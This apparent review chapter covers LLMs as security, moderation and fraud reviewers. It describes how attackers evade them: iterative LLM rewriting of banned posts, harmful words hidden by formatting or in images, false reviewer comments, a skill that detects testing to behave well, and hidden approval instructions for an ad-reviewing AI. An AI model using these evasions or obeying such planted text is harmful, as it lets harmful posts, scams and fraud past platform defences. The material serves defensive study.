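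SkillDetonate's 87% detection rate may also be too high. Ji and colleagues began with 703 real malicious skills and excluded 81 whose harmful behaviour they could not reproduce in their environment. If SkillDetonate missed all 81, its detection rate would fall to about 77%. It also missed some of the remaining skills because they needed a server that no longer existed or an account or key that the researchers had not supplied, and a few because they ran out of time. The Hades campaign included a similar case, a package that contained only the code that finds and starts the main script. Socket suggests that another package may have been meant to supply the script. Running the first package alone would reveal a suspicious download but no theft.

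Most of the misses, however, happened because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out, so SkillDetonate had no harmful behaviour to record. Ji and colleagues propose training an agent to follow every instruction inside the isolated environment. They also warn that a skill could instruct the agent to check whether it is being tested and behave well if so, much as Skynet looked for signs of a virtual machine.

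A safety refusal has the same effect. If an agent refuses to steal a password in the test, the record shows no theft, but a different agent on a customer's computer might obey. SkillDetonate would have to report such a run as incomplete and have another agent repeat it, because a run without a theft is evidence of safety only if the agent followed the skill's instructions.

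## Moderating posts whose authors are trying to get past the moderator

A marketplace can run a suspicious skill to see whether it steals a password, but a platform's moderator has to work out what a post means, because any harm lies in the meaning. Phishers and malware authors often add text that only a machine will read, whereas someone trying to get a forbidden post past a moderator usually needs a message that people understand but the machine doesn't.

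### Who moderates with language models

*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy et al., 2026) describes how large platforms check posts in stages. An automatic classifier first labels each post safe or unsafe, often with a score. The platform acts on the clear cases and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. An LLM can serve as the classifier, reading every post, or as a reviewer, reading only the doubtful posts with the rule that applies and returning a verdict and a reason. If the classifier confidently labels a harmful post safe, no reviewer will see it unless another user reports it.

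Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is moving much of its content review from people to LLMs. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), Meta had used AI for years to detect spam and abuse, and paid companies such as Accenture for human review. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on those companies and more on AI, and it was already testing LLM-based tools. In June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

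Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people still write the rules, test the models and make the most consequential decisions. People also make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account, but Meta does not promise this for appeals about a single post. In a statement quoted by RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, Meta says AI is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to "areas where adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams. LLMs will therefore judge many of the posts whose authors try hardest to evade them.

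Meta reports that in early tests, AI caught more than twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as people and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It also reports that another system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives a broader comparison, in which Meta's LLMs made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. These figures are probably closer to typical performance, since the 60% comes from one policy area.

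All these figures are relative. For every 100 errors human reviewers made on a set of posts, the LLMs made 87, but Meta does not say how many posts were in the set or how many of the errors were wrongful removals. Its announcement also contains no figures on appeals or reversed removals. The Financial Times expects the change to save Meta billions a year, which gives the company a strong reason to present it favourably, although Meta says its motive is quality.

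Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) say that better models could reduce wrongful removals and spare reviewers from the worst material. They also warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they ask Meta to publish its test results, including those from simulated attacks. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) classes the change as a hazard rather than an incident, because the reports describe a credible risk but no actual harm.

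### Why a post is harder to judge than a program

Nearly everyone would call a program that steals passwords malicious, though malware analysts disagree about some programs, such as adware. Many moderation rules, by contrast, apply only on the platform that made them. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule from Chinese platforms that forbids advertisers from luring customers elsewhere. Explicit contact details break the rule, but a vague "message me" does not. Many other sites would allow both.

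Whether a post is hateful can also depend on its context. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026) quotes the post "hope everything goes well at berkeley today" from a research collection of hate speech, which labels it hateful, apparently because the poster was cheering on white supremacists. A moderator who sees only the sentence can't know this. Before anyone tried to mislead it, GPT-5.1 agreed with the labels on 76% of a balanced sample from the collection. Some of its errors may be reasonable disagreements.

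A phishing detector can look up who owns a domain, and a skill scanner can record which files a skill opens, but a moderator seldom has such a fact to check. The author of a post can also change every word as long as readers still understand it, whereas a phisher needs a working form and a malware author needs working code.

Someone who writes a post can see within minutes whether it is still up and try again if it isn't, whereas someone who hides a message to an AI analyst in malware may never learn whether a model read it. A moderator that removes a legitimate post silences the person who wrote it, and a successful appeal may come too late if the post was about a protest or an election.

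### Rewriting a post until it passes

EvoHarmBench measures what happens when authors keep trying to evade moderation. Jian and colleagues at Alibaba, which develops its own moderation models, collected 5,002 Chinese posts from shopping, social media and local-service platforms. The posts had all escaped moderation until users reported them. They promote gambling or pornography, insult people, spread spam or lure customers elsewhere. Their authors had disguised them with sound-alike characters, extra symbols and coded expressions. Five professional moderators recorded what the posts really meant.

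The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar meanings and disguises. For each group, they looked for one rewriting strategy that would work on all its posts. Each round has four steps:

1. An LLM rewrites every post in the group according to the current strategy.
2. The moderator blocks or passes each rewritten post and gives a reason.
3. An LLM compares each new version with the original and scores how well the harmful meaning has survived.
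4. An LLM studies the results and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp does all the work except the moderating. The score of a strategy s on a group of n posts is

score(s) = (1/n) Σ bᵢ × cᵢ

where bᵢ is 1 if post i passes and 0 if the moderator blocks it, and cᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the harmful meaning remains. A post that passes because it has become harmless therefore adds nothing. For the final results, an attack on a post succeeds if the post passes and c is at least 0.5.

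| Moderator | Original posts missed | Successful attacks after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

These were leading models in the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. Success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, so a platform that limited attempts would probably have to set the limit very low.

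Testing the seven models only on the original posts could have made them seem more reliable than they were. In a group of posts directing readers to accounts on other social media, the models caught every original but missed 94% of the rewritten versions. For posts promoting gambling sites, the miss rate rose from zero to 86%. Insults were the hardest to disguise, with an average success rate of 63%, compared with 92% for pornography. This may be because an insult loses its force when it is obscure, while people looking for pornography or a casino will take the trouble to decode an advertisement.

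### How realistic the rewriting attack is

The attack has advantages over an ordinary author. It uses the moderator's reasons, while authors usually learn only whether a post was allowed. An average group has 22 posts, so twelve rounds require more than 260 submissions, and a platform might notice so many near-copies. The researchers also measured each strategy on the same posts they had used to develop it.

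An attacker could avoid the attention by practising on a different model. Jian and colleagues tested posts rewritten to get past GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini on one of the other two, and 49–55% of the attacks succeeded. But the three models had missed 32–37% of the original posts, so the rewriting added 14 to 21 percentage points, about half the gain from rewriting against the target model itself.

The choice of rewriting model mattered even more. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek's model had a 73% success rate. Qwen3-32B succeeded 40% of the time, hardly better than leaving the posts unchanged. GPT-5.5 managed only 12%, because it refused, added a warning or wrote something that obeyed the rules for four-fifths of the requests. Safety training, which can stop a scanner from examining malware, protected the moderator here. That protection fails once attackers can get a capable model that will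 rewrite the posts, as DeepSeek's did.

Human judges checked whether the harmful meaning had survived in 438 rewritten posts that had passed a moderator, and they still saw the harm in 81% of them. The automatic comparison was not very informative, since the judges saw harm in 84% of the posts it had counted as successes and 77% of those it had counted as failures.

The comparison overlooked many harmful posts but also counted some harmless ones, so the success rates are not necessarily lower bounds, although Jian and colleagues conclude that they are. If the judges' percentages apply to the seven leading models, the true average lies between about 67% and 82%, depending on how many of the apparent failures had passed the moderator. Both figures are far above the 38% for the original posts.

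The researchers tried one defence, training three small models on 5,000 posts from a real platform, half harmful and half harmless. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 89% against one model, barely changed against the second, and rose from 91% to 93% against the third. Training on ordinary violations did not prepare the models for authors who revise their posts.

A stricter prompt might work better. The test prompts included an instruction not to block too much, which may explain part of the high miss rates, though not the increase after rewriting. EvoHarmBench contains no harmless posts, so it can't show how many a stricter prompt would wrongly block. As with phishing pages, if 1% of posts break the rules, wrongly blocking an additional 1% of the harmless ones would add almost as many wrongful removals as there are violations.

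### Text that people read and models miss

Yang and colleagues hid a short harmful sentence in a harmless hotel or film review by spreading its words through the review and making them stand out, for example with bold type or highlighting. Readers can connect the marked words, but a moderation system normally receives only the text, not its appearance, so its input is a favourable review with a few odd words in it.

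The researchers tested 108 combinations of layout and style on 120 participants to find out which formats people could read, then tested the best 21 on another 250. The second group had to type the harmful words they saw, and 92% of them recognised the message in the most legible format. The researchers then used that format to test automatic moderators, some of which also guard chatbots, on five categories of harmful text. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the categories.

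| Moderator | Plain harmful sentences detected | Disguised sentences detected, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 75–98% | 0% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 61–89% | 12–17% |

Detection by the main systems fell below 1% with three attempts in different formats, while at least 86% of people could still read the message. Older attacks that misspell words or replace them with synonyms got only 8–10% of harmful sentences past GPT-4o. Most of these systems date from 2025 or earlier.

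Four older classifiers that don't use an LLM detected 15–20% of the disguised sentences, more than most of the newer systems did. They were worse than the newer systems at detecting plain harmful sentences, catching 60–69%. A platform that replaces its old classifier with an LLM could therefore lose some protection against this attack even as its ordinary accuracy improves.

The participants knew that the texts might contain harmful language, so someone scrolling through reviews might overlook a message that these paid readers found. Guessing does not explain the result, since participants in a separate test saw harm in only about 3% of harmless texts. Platforms also differ in the formatting they allow, but even without highlighting, the attack worked nearly every time within three attempts, using formats that at least 84% of participants could read.

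Much of the effect comes from the harmless text alone. Scattering the harmful words through a review, without formatting, got about 70% of them past Perspective API. Yang and colleagues report that adding highlighting raised this to 99%. The increase is hard to explain if the moderator received only plain text, because the highlighting should have affected only the human reader.

The researchers found that changing the score at which a system blocks a post gave little protection and made the system less accurate on a balanced set of harmful and harmless text. Removing all formatting would not be enough either, since capital letters alone made the message legible to about 80% of participants. They recommend training models on the disguises, but did not measure how well this works or how many harmless posts it would block, given that many ordinary authors use bold type and capitals for emphasis.

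Another defence could be for the moderator to examine a picture of the displayed post, in line with Graham-Cumming's 2003 advice that spam filters should judge a message as the recipient sees it. The picture would restore the missing formatting, but the model would still have to notice that the marked words form a sentence. Yang and colleagues did not test this defence.

### Words hidden in pictures

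A model that is given the picture may still miss what a person sees in it. For *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues made more than 4,500 posts in which a picture hides one word of a harmful message. In one picture, the bodies, hair and picnic mats of a family on a beach form the word "die", and the caption turns it into encouragement to commit suicide. Neither the picture nor the caption is clearly harmful without the hidden word.

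Four people who knew that the pictures contained words each examined 300 posts. The researchers gave the same task to twelve models that can read images, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

| How the picture shows the word | People who read it | Models' success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Black letters on a white background | Not tested | 49–100% |
| Objects such as shells arranged as letters | 97% | 29–91% |
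| The whole scene forms the letters | 96% | 0–2% |
| Slight changes in brightness | 98% | About 2–9% |

The models could read most words made of objects but almost none formed by the whole scene. Larger models did not do clearly better than smaller ones from the same family, probably because the extra capacity was in the part that handles language, not the part that processes images.

People who did not expect a hidden word were less reliable. Li and colleagues showed six posts to 114 participants, and 64–89% judged them harmful, depending on the kind of picture and the device. Participants using phones did better than those using computers, perhaps because a small picture makes the overall shape easier to see. Shrinking the picture also helped the models by removing distracting detail. A platform could do this easily by showing the moderator both a full-size copy and a smaller one.

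Training helped much more. The researchers trained the image-processing part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 1,500 of their posts. The model's success rate rose from 0.5% to 89% at reading words formed by a whole scene, and from 5% to 76% at reading words formed by brightness. Its general ability to answer questions about images hardly changed. This suggests that the weakness came from a lack of suitable training and that newer models could overcome it.

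However, the model was trained and tested on the same three kinds of disguise, so an attacker who uses a fourth might still succeed. The test also contained only harmful posts. Before training, the model called 31% of the posts in which a whole scene forms the words harmful, although it could read almost none of those words, so it must have based some of its correct verdicts on something else. A model that has learned to look for hidden words might also find them in innocent holiday photographs, but Li and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

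### False comments from reviewers

On some platforms, an LLM gives a verdict on a post, a human reviewer comments, and the LLM decides again. Lu and colleagues tested what happens when the comment is false, using two English collections of posts that people had labelled hateful or normal. After each model gave its verdict, the researchers told it that a trained human annotator had reached the opposite one.

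The false comment took one of four forms: a bare contradiction of the verdict, a reason specific to the post, a different rule for what counts as hateful, or both a reason and a rule. To clear a hateful post, which Lu and colleagues call whitewashing, the comment might present the post as a joke and say that only direct, intentional attacks count. To condemn a harmless post, which they call smearing, it might claim that the post contains a coded insult and say that indirect prejudice also counts.

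The next table shows how often the models judged posts correctly in one of the collections, before and after a comment that combined a false rule with a false reason.

| Model | Hateful posts, before | Hateful posts, after | Harmless posts, before | Harmless posts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 56% | 90% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 64% | 80% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 | 83% | 34% | 89% | 41% |
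| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 38% | 67% | 6% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 65% | 60% | 91% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 1% | 71% | 8% |

Even a contradiction with no reason given reduced Claude's overall accuracy from 86% to 42%, while GPT-5.1's fell only from 84% to 81%. The two models were about equally accurate before the comment, so a platform could not have predicted this difference from an ordinary test.

Most of the models were easier to push towards condemning a harmless post than towards clearing a hateful one. Gemma4-E4B is an extreme example, since false comments hardly affected its verdicts on hateful posts but reversed most of its correct verdicts on harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B was easier to push the other way and cleared nearly every hateful post. An attacker who knows which model a platform uses could choose an attack to suit it.

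In the Qwen3.5 family, the largest model was more accurate than the smallest without comments (79% versus 65%) but less accurate after the combined false comment (20% versus 43%). The smallest model looks better under attack mainly because it called most posts hateful regardless. Asking a model to reconsider, without giving it any new argument, did not restore the lost accuracy, and GPT-5.1 became even less accurate.

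A platform can't simply hide all comments from the model, because honest ones are useful. When the comments argued for the correct label, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 76% to 97%. False comments of the same kind reduced it to 22%. If f is the share of comments that are false, and false comments fall on posts at random, then

accuracy = 97% − 75% × f

Reviewers' comments raise the model's accuracy above its unaided 76% as long as fewer than about 28% of the comments are false, so careless reviewers are unlikely to make the system worse than it would be without them. But a single dishonest reviewer could target a few posts and decide most of those cases while the average accuracy stayed high.

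### Getting harmless posts removed

Attackers may want a moderation system to produce a false positive, whereas in phishing and malware they mostly want the system to miss something. A political group can gain when a platform removes a critic's post, a seller when it removes a rival's listing, and a harasser when it removes a victim's account. Because the platform carries out the removal, the target may never learn that someone else caused it.

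The attack on a post that Lu and colleagues describe requires access to the reviewers' comments, which a dishonest contractor or someone with a stolen account could have. Ordinary users can try mass reporting, in which many accounts report the same harmless post. If every report leads to a new review, each review is another chance for a mistake. If each review independently had a 2% chance of wrongly removing the post, 50 reviews would have a 64% chance of removing it.

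An LLM that always gives the same answer to the same post would remove this advantage, but it could lose that protection if the platform also gave it the text or number of the reports. A report that argues that a post is secretly racist resembles Lu and colleagues' false comments, although it comes from someone with less authority. Their study did not include user reports, so the size of the effect is unknown. Fifty reports from accounts that one person controls are a single piece of evidence, like the planted string that three analysis tools reported to the same model. A platform would need to track which accounts act together and count each group once.

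Appeals let people restore posts that were wrongly removed, but people who write harmful posts can use them too. They can argue that the post was a joke, a quotation or friendly teasing, which are the same arguments found in whitewashing comments. If an LLM decides the appeal, it needs protection from false arguments that a harmful post is harmless or that a harmless post is harmful. A wave of false reports can also create so many appeals that human reviewers fall behind, which keeps harmless posts offline for longer.

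Appeals are also an incomplete measure of wrongful removals. Some people don't appeal, and reviewers may uphold a mistake because they defer to the model's first verdict, as the analysts in Bono's trial often did. A platform could get a better estimate by having people review a random sample of removed posts without seeing the model's verdict.

### Defences against false comments and their cost

Lu and colleagues tested several defences against the combined rule and reason. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on the same posts as before.

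| Situation | Hateful posts judged correctly | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | 85% | 33% |
| False comment, no defence | 38% | 94% |
| False comment, plus a correct comment | Nearly 100% | 92% |
| Instruction to ignore the comment and judge again | 42% | 53% |
| Model trained on such comments | 89% | 19% |

Adding a correct comment before the false one raised overall accuracy from 22% to 54%, but this gain was misleading because the model had started to label almost everything hateful. With Gemma4-E4B, the defence increased the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged from 70% to 76%. It would also be difficult to use, because a platform that could always supply a correct comment would already know the right verdict.

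The instruction to judge again helped more with harmless posts than with hateful ones, where it made little difference. It hardly helped Gemma4-E4B with either. Combining the two methods might compensate for some of their weaknesses, but the researchers did not test this.

Training was by far the most effective defence. Three small models trained on exchanges with false comments lost only 1–3% of their accuracy when they were shown such comments again, compared with 53–97% before training. They also became more accurate when there was no comment. In the second collection, training reduced the share of harmless posts that Qwen3-8B wrongly flagged from 64% to 22%, but increased the share of hateful posts it missed from 7% to 21%. A platform that cares most about catching hate speech might not accept that trade-off.

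Lu and colleagues do not report whether the trained models still accepted honest corrections. If the models had learned to disregard every comment, reviewers could no longer correct their mistakes. A platform could instead withhold any comment that contradicts the first verdict from the model, and send the post to a second person who sees neither the comment nor the verdict. This takes human time on every disagreement, including when the first reviewer was right.

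## Scam detection and fraud review

Moderators seldom have outside facts to check a post against, but banks, shops and advertising networks usually have records of payments, deliveries and accounts, most of which the fraudster did not write. How much these records help depends on the task.

| Job | What the fraudster supplies | Facts that are harder for the fraudster to control |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a message is a scam | The wording, the links and often the sender's displayed name | Age of the linked site, other recipients' reports, whether the supposed sender really sent the message |
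| Reviewing an advertiser or merchant | The advertisement, the page it leads to, the business description and customer comments | Age of the account, payment history, customers' complaints and refund demands |
| Reviewing a claim, refund request or identity document | The description, photographs, receipts and scanned documents | Order history, the carrier's delivery record, earlier claims, the issuing authority's files |

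A phone app that filters text messages may receive only their wording and links. A shop reviewing a refund request knows much more, because it sold the item and has a record of the customer's past purchases.

### How well LLMs recognise scam messages

In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026), Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues tested nine LLMs on 2,742 messages. They took the text from screenshots on a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam, from Google Images, and from paid participants. The participants had been asked for legitimate messages, but the researchers judged 279 of their 857 submissions to be scams. Some of the researchers work for Gen Digital, which owns Norton and sells protection against scams.

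The collection contains 1,295 messages labelled as scams, 645 as clean and 802 as uncertain. The uncertain label, which covers 29% of the collection, is for messages that even experts could not judge without further information, such as the sender's address.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date. Llama 3.1 70B did best, labelling 65% of messages correctly when the prompt included ten examples. OpenAI's o1 got 64% with a simple instruction and no examples. Labelling every message a scam would have scored 47%. o1 recognised 92% of the scams but only 58% of the clean messages and 23% of the uncertain ones, so it often gave a definite label where the experts were unsure. The much smaller Llama 3 8B recognised only 2% of the clean messages. Adding a list of common signs of a scam to its prompt raised this to 65%, but reduced the share of scams it recognised from 99%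 to 82%.

The researchers also sorted 1,026 of the scams into 25 types and counted how many o1 recognised. These are the nine largest groups.

| Type of scam | Messages | Recognised by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scareware, such as false virus warnings | 41 | 100% |
| Package delivery | 121 | 99% |
| Invoice | 84 | 99% |
| Technical support | 39 | 97% |
| Job offer | 188 | 95% |
| Investment | 64 | 91% |
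| Phishing by text message | 78 | 90% |
| Other phishing | 133 | 88% |
| Online shop | 92 | 73% |
| All 25 types | 1,026 | 90% |

Topcuoglu and colleagues suggest that shop and phishing scams were harder for the model because they often depend on web pages it could not see. A message advertising cheap shoes may accurately describe what a shop lists, even if the shop never delivers.

### Unfamiliar scams and specialised models

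The researchers also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 1,200 of their messages. It labelled 59% of a separate test set correctly, more than the smaller LLMs. An unnamed security company then ran BERT and Llama 3.1 70B on 59,991 of its own messages. BERT's score fell to 39%, while Llama's stayed at 60%.

Those percentages make the difference look slightly larger than it is, because BERT's test set had equal numbers of each label, while about half of the company's messages were scams. Averaging the recall for the three labels removes this effect.

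| Average recall over the three labels | Researchers' messages | Company's messages |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on 1,200 messages | 59% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra training | 54% | 53% |

BERT did slightly better than Llama on messages like those it was trained on, but much worse on unfamiliar ones. Topcuoglu and colleagues think Llama was more stable because its general training covered many kinds of fraud and ordinary business, so it can recognise a scam without having seen a similar example. They did not test this explanation. BERT is hundreds of times smaller than Llama and was trained on few examples, and they concede that retraining it might close the gap. They also did not run any of their specially trained LLMs on the company's data.

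Gen Digital could benefit from a finding that large general models cope with new scams, and outsiders cannot check the company's private messages. But the paper also stresses how often LLMs fail and recommends combining them with older methods, so it does not read as promotion. Llama's 60% was only eight points higher than the score from labeling all the company's messages as scams.

Specialised models have done both better and worse in other tests. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), two small models trained on labelled scam messages were right 99% of the time, compared with 97% and 87% for two commercial LLMs. One of the commercial models, Gemini, labelled 351 of 1,426 harmless messages as scams. Mistral Fraud, which its developers trained on artificial fraud transcripts, did far worse on real messages, flagging 60% of the harmless conversations in *Read This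 Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). Specialised training seems to help when incoming messages resemble the training data, but scammers have an incentive to write messages that differ from it.

### Scams that begin with a conversation

The study by Lu, Medeiros and colleagues is larger and includes newer models. They collected 175,430 scam exchanges that people posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025, and asked each model whether the text looked like a scam. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams and Llama 3.3 missed 6.9%. Llama 3.3 flagged only 0.5% of the harmless conversations, but these were chats about general topics. Genuine bank alerts and delivery notices look much more like scams, so its false-positive rate on a real phone would probably be higher.

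The models did well on unpaid-toll and postal scams, which follow fixed templates and contain a link. They had most trouble with scams that begin with a friendly message apparently sent to the wrong number. The sender wants a reply and may ask for money only after a long conversation, often on another app, so the opening message may look no different from an honest mistake. Each year, reports of scams that depend on a reply roughly doubled, while reports of those that depend on a link grew 57%, though part of the increase may be due to people reporting more.

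GPT-5, accessed through Microsoft's Azure service, also refused to judge 6,149 of the scams (3.5%) because of inappropriate content such as swearing. Lu, Medeiros and colleagues point out that a scammer could provoke such refusals on purpose. Swearing would make a message supposedly from a bank less believable, but it would matter less in a threat or an extortion message.

Looking up the links in a message can provide evidence independent of the scammer's text, but it often finds nothing. Of 31,288 web addresses in the same collection of scams, 22,344 had never been scanned on VirusTotal, and another 5,729 had been scanned but not flagged by any antivirus engine. At least one engine had flagged the rest, about one address in ten.

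A model can also give too much weight to the lack of a warning. When Topcuoglu and colleagues added safety ratings for links to the prompt, GPT-4o's recall on scams fell from 88% to 49%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 83% to 11%. They had instructed the models to call a message a scam if any link was unsafe, but had not explained how to interpret a good rating or a missing one. The models may have treated either as evidence that a message was not a scam. A system that gives a model such ratings should therefore also explain that an unreported link is not known to be safe.

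### Rewritten scam messages

Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities*, measured how much rewording a message helps a scammer evade detection. They collected 530 scams and 544 harmless messages, and had GPT-4 produce 126 rewritten scams with a more professional tone and fewer obvious warning signs. They tested three models, all now well out of date, and gave each a few ordinary scams as examples in its prompt.

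| Model | Recall, original scams | Recall, rewritten scams | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 67% | 87% | 79% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 85% | 72% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 70% | 69% | 62% |

Recall fell by 13 to 15 percentage points for every model. Claude's accuracy hardly changed because its precision improved slightly, so a company that monitored only accuracy would have missed the drop in recall. Replacing the examples in the prompt with rewritten scams restored some of the lost recall, for example raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 67% to 77%.

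Chang and colleagues describe the changes as small, but not all of them were. In one loan offer, GPT-4 added a location, widened the range of interest rates and replaced the contact details. In another case, it turned a vague job advertisement into an offer of a ten-week paid internship with mentoring and social events. The new text reads like a real vacancy, and only the sender's identity could show that it is not, so "uncertain" might be the best verdict a model could reach from the words alone. The researchers did not test whether the rewritten scams would still persuade people to reply.

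In *Scam Shield* (2025), Chang, Sarkar and colleagues describe their later system, which combines an LLM with four older machine-learning classifiers that need little compute. The classifiers label each message first, and if all four agree, the system accepts their label. Otherwise it passes the message to the LLM, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 20,000 ordinary scams, rewritten scams and harmless messages.

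| On the earlier set of messages | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, examples in the prompt | 59% | 51% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, specially trained | 87% | 89% | 82% |
| Specially trained, with the four classifiers | 90% | 95% | 85% |

The vote also cut the average time per message from 1.91 to 0.83 seconds, since many messages never reached the LLM. But a scam message that all four classifiers misclassify never reaches it either.

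The gain from training is probably smaller against new kinds of rewriting. The training and test messages came from some of the same websites, and the researchers used nearly the same rewriting instructions for both. One of the four older programs, which compares a message with the most similar known examples, reached 86% accuracy by itself, which suggests that the test messages were not very different from the training messages. Even on this test, the full system recognised only 73% of romance scams, compared with 98% of loan scams.

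Two other studies show that a detector's resistance to one kind of change is a poor guide to its resistance to another. *SoK* (2025) rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages using different methods and found that the choice of method significantly changed detectors' results. The results also depended on which model wrote the messages. One detector caught 7% of the messages from a DeepSeek model, while another caught 88%.

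Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested products that people use, including three phone apps and several online services. They sent messages from a new phone number so the sender's reputation could not influence the verdict. Every system missed more than 5% of the unaltered spam, and all did worse on altered messages, including some with changes that a reader can't see. When the researchers trained their own models on altered spam, the models resisted similar alterations well but remained weak against letters replaced with characters that look the same but have different computer codes.

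The best defence in tests by Salman and colleagues was a group of dissimilar models that blocks a message even if only a minority of them flag it. This increases false positives, so they recommend different settings for different traffic. A phone company might accept more wrongly blocked advertisements, but a bank's login codes have to arrive. The tests used fixed alterations, so a scammer who can try messages against the filter should evade it more often than the results suggest, as with the rewritten posts in EvoHarmBench.

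### Instructions to an advertisement reviewer

An advertising network has to judge the advertiser's business as well as the text of the advertisement. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page selling "military" glasses that contained 24 hidden passages aimed at an AI reviewer. Some claimed that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. Others repeated the order to approve it in several languages, or tried to insert a finished approval into the data format that the reviewer's program might use. This advertiser was unusually persistent, since three-quarters of the pages on which Unit 42 found injections had only one.

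A script added some of the text after a delay, so a reviewer who fetched only the page's original code would have missed it. A button to buy the glasses appeared only after the visitor clicked on a fake discount, and it led to a different website.

There is no evidence that the attack worked, although Unit 42 calls it a bypass in one heading and the news site AI Productivity reported it as a documented success. The page was online, but anyone can publish a page, and Unit 42 does not identify a network that accepted the advertisement.

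The network could easily check the false approval against its own compliance team's records. Its other records may be more informative about the advertiser than the page is. They show when the account was opened, whether advertisers it banned have used the same payment card, and how many buyers later complained. A new advertiser has few such records but may be honest. The network can limit the risk by capping a new account's spending until customers have had time to receive their orders.

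### False photographs in refund claims

Many shops refund cheap items without asking for them back. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, explains that shipping and inspecting a return can cost more than the item is worth, so the shop relies on a photograph of the damage. Image generators now make such photographs easy to fake.

Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026) describes a customer who claimed that a set of sheets had arrived torn. The seller's chief executive noticed that the cloth in the customer's photos did not fray as cotton does, and one photo still had an AI watermark. A search of recent claims found a few other suspicious images. Digiday, which also carries the story, reports that fraudsters have used AI to make shipping receipts, police reports and large numbers of angry complaints. OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated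 Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026), a machine-written summary, mentions fake photos of damage on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have introduced AI tools to detect such images.

It is unclear how common these claims are. In Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026), Forter, which sells fraud prevention, calls them the fastest-growing form of return abuse. The claims could be growing quickly and still be rare, and one person interviewed for the Digiday article said the problem was "not all that frequent, thankfully". American regulators are still collecting information. *When Recalls Go Rogue*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that the Consumer Product Safety Commission asked companies in April 2026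 about false claims for recalled products, including claims made with AI.

A simple calculation shows why shops accept photographs at all. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, v the refund, r the share of false claims that an inspection would expose, and c the cost of the return and inspection. Ignoring the resale value of the item, an inspection pays for itself if

p × r × v > c

If an inspection costs $20 and exposes 80% of false claims, a shop should inspect a claim on a $60 set of sheets only if the chance of fraud is above about 42%. For a $600 sofa with the same inspection cost, the threshold is about 4%. A fraudster can therefore make many claims that are each too small to justify an inspection. Comparing a claim with existing records costs far less than having the item returned, so it can be worthwhile even for the sheets.

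### How much is known about attacks on AI claims reviewers

These cases involve false evidence that could deceive a person or any kind of program, and they don't show an LLM following instructions hidden in a claim. There is little public evidence of attacks aimed specifically at LLMs that review refunds, insurance claims or identity documents, and little testing of such attacks. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 18 studies of LLMs in fraud detection and investigation. Most had no adversarial tests, and none of the work in the wider survey tested a complete fraud-review system against several kinds of attack.

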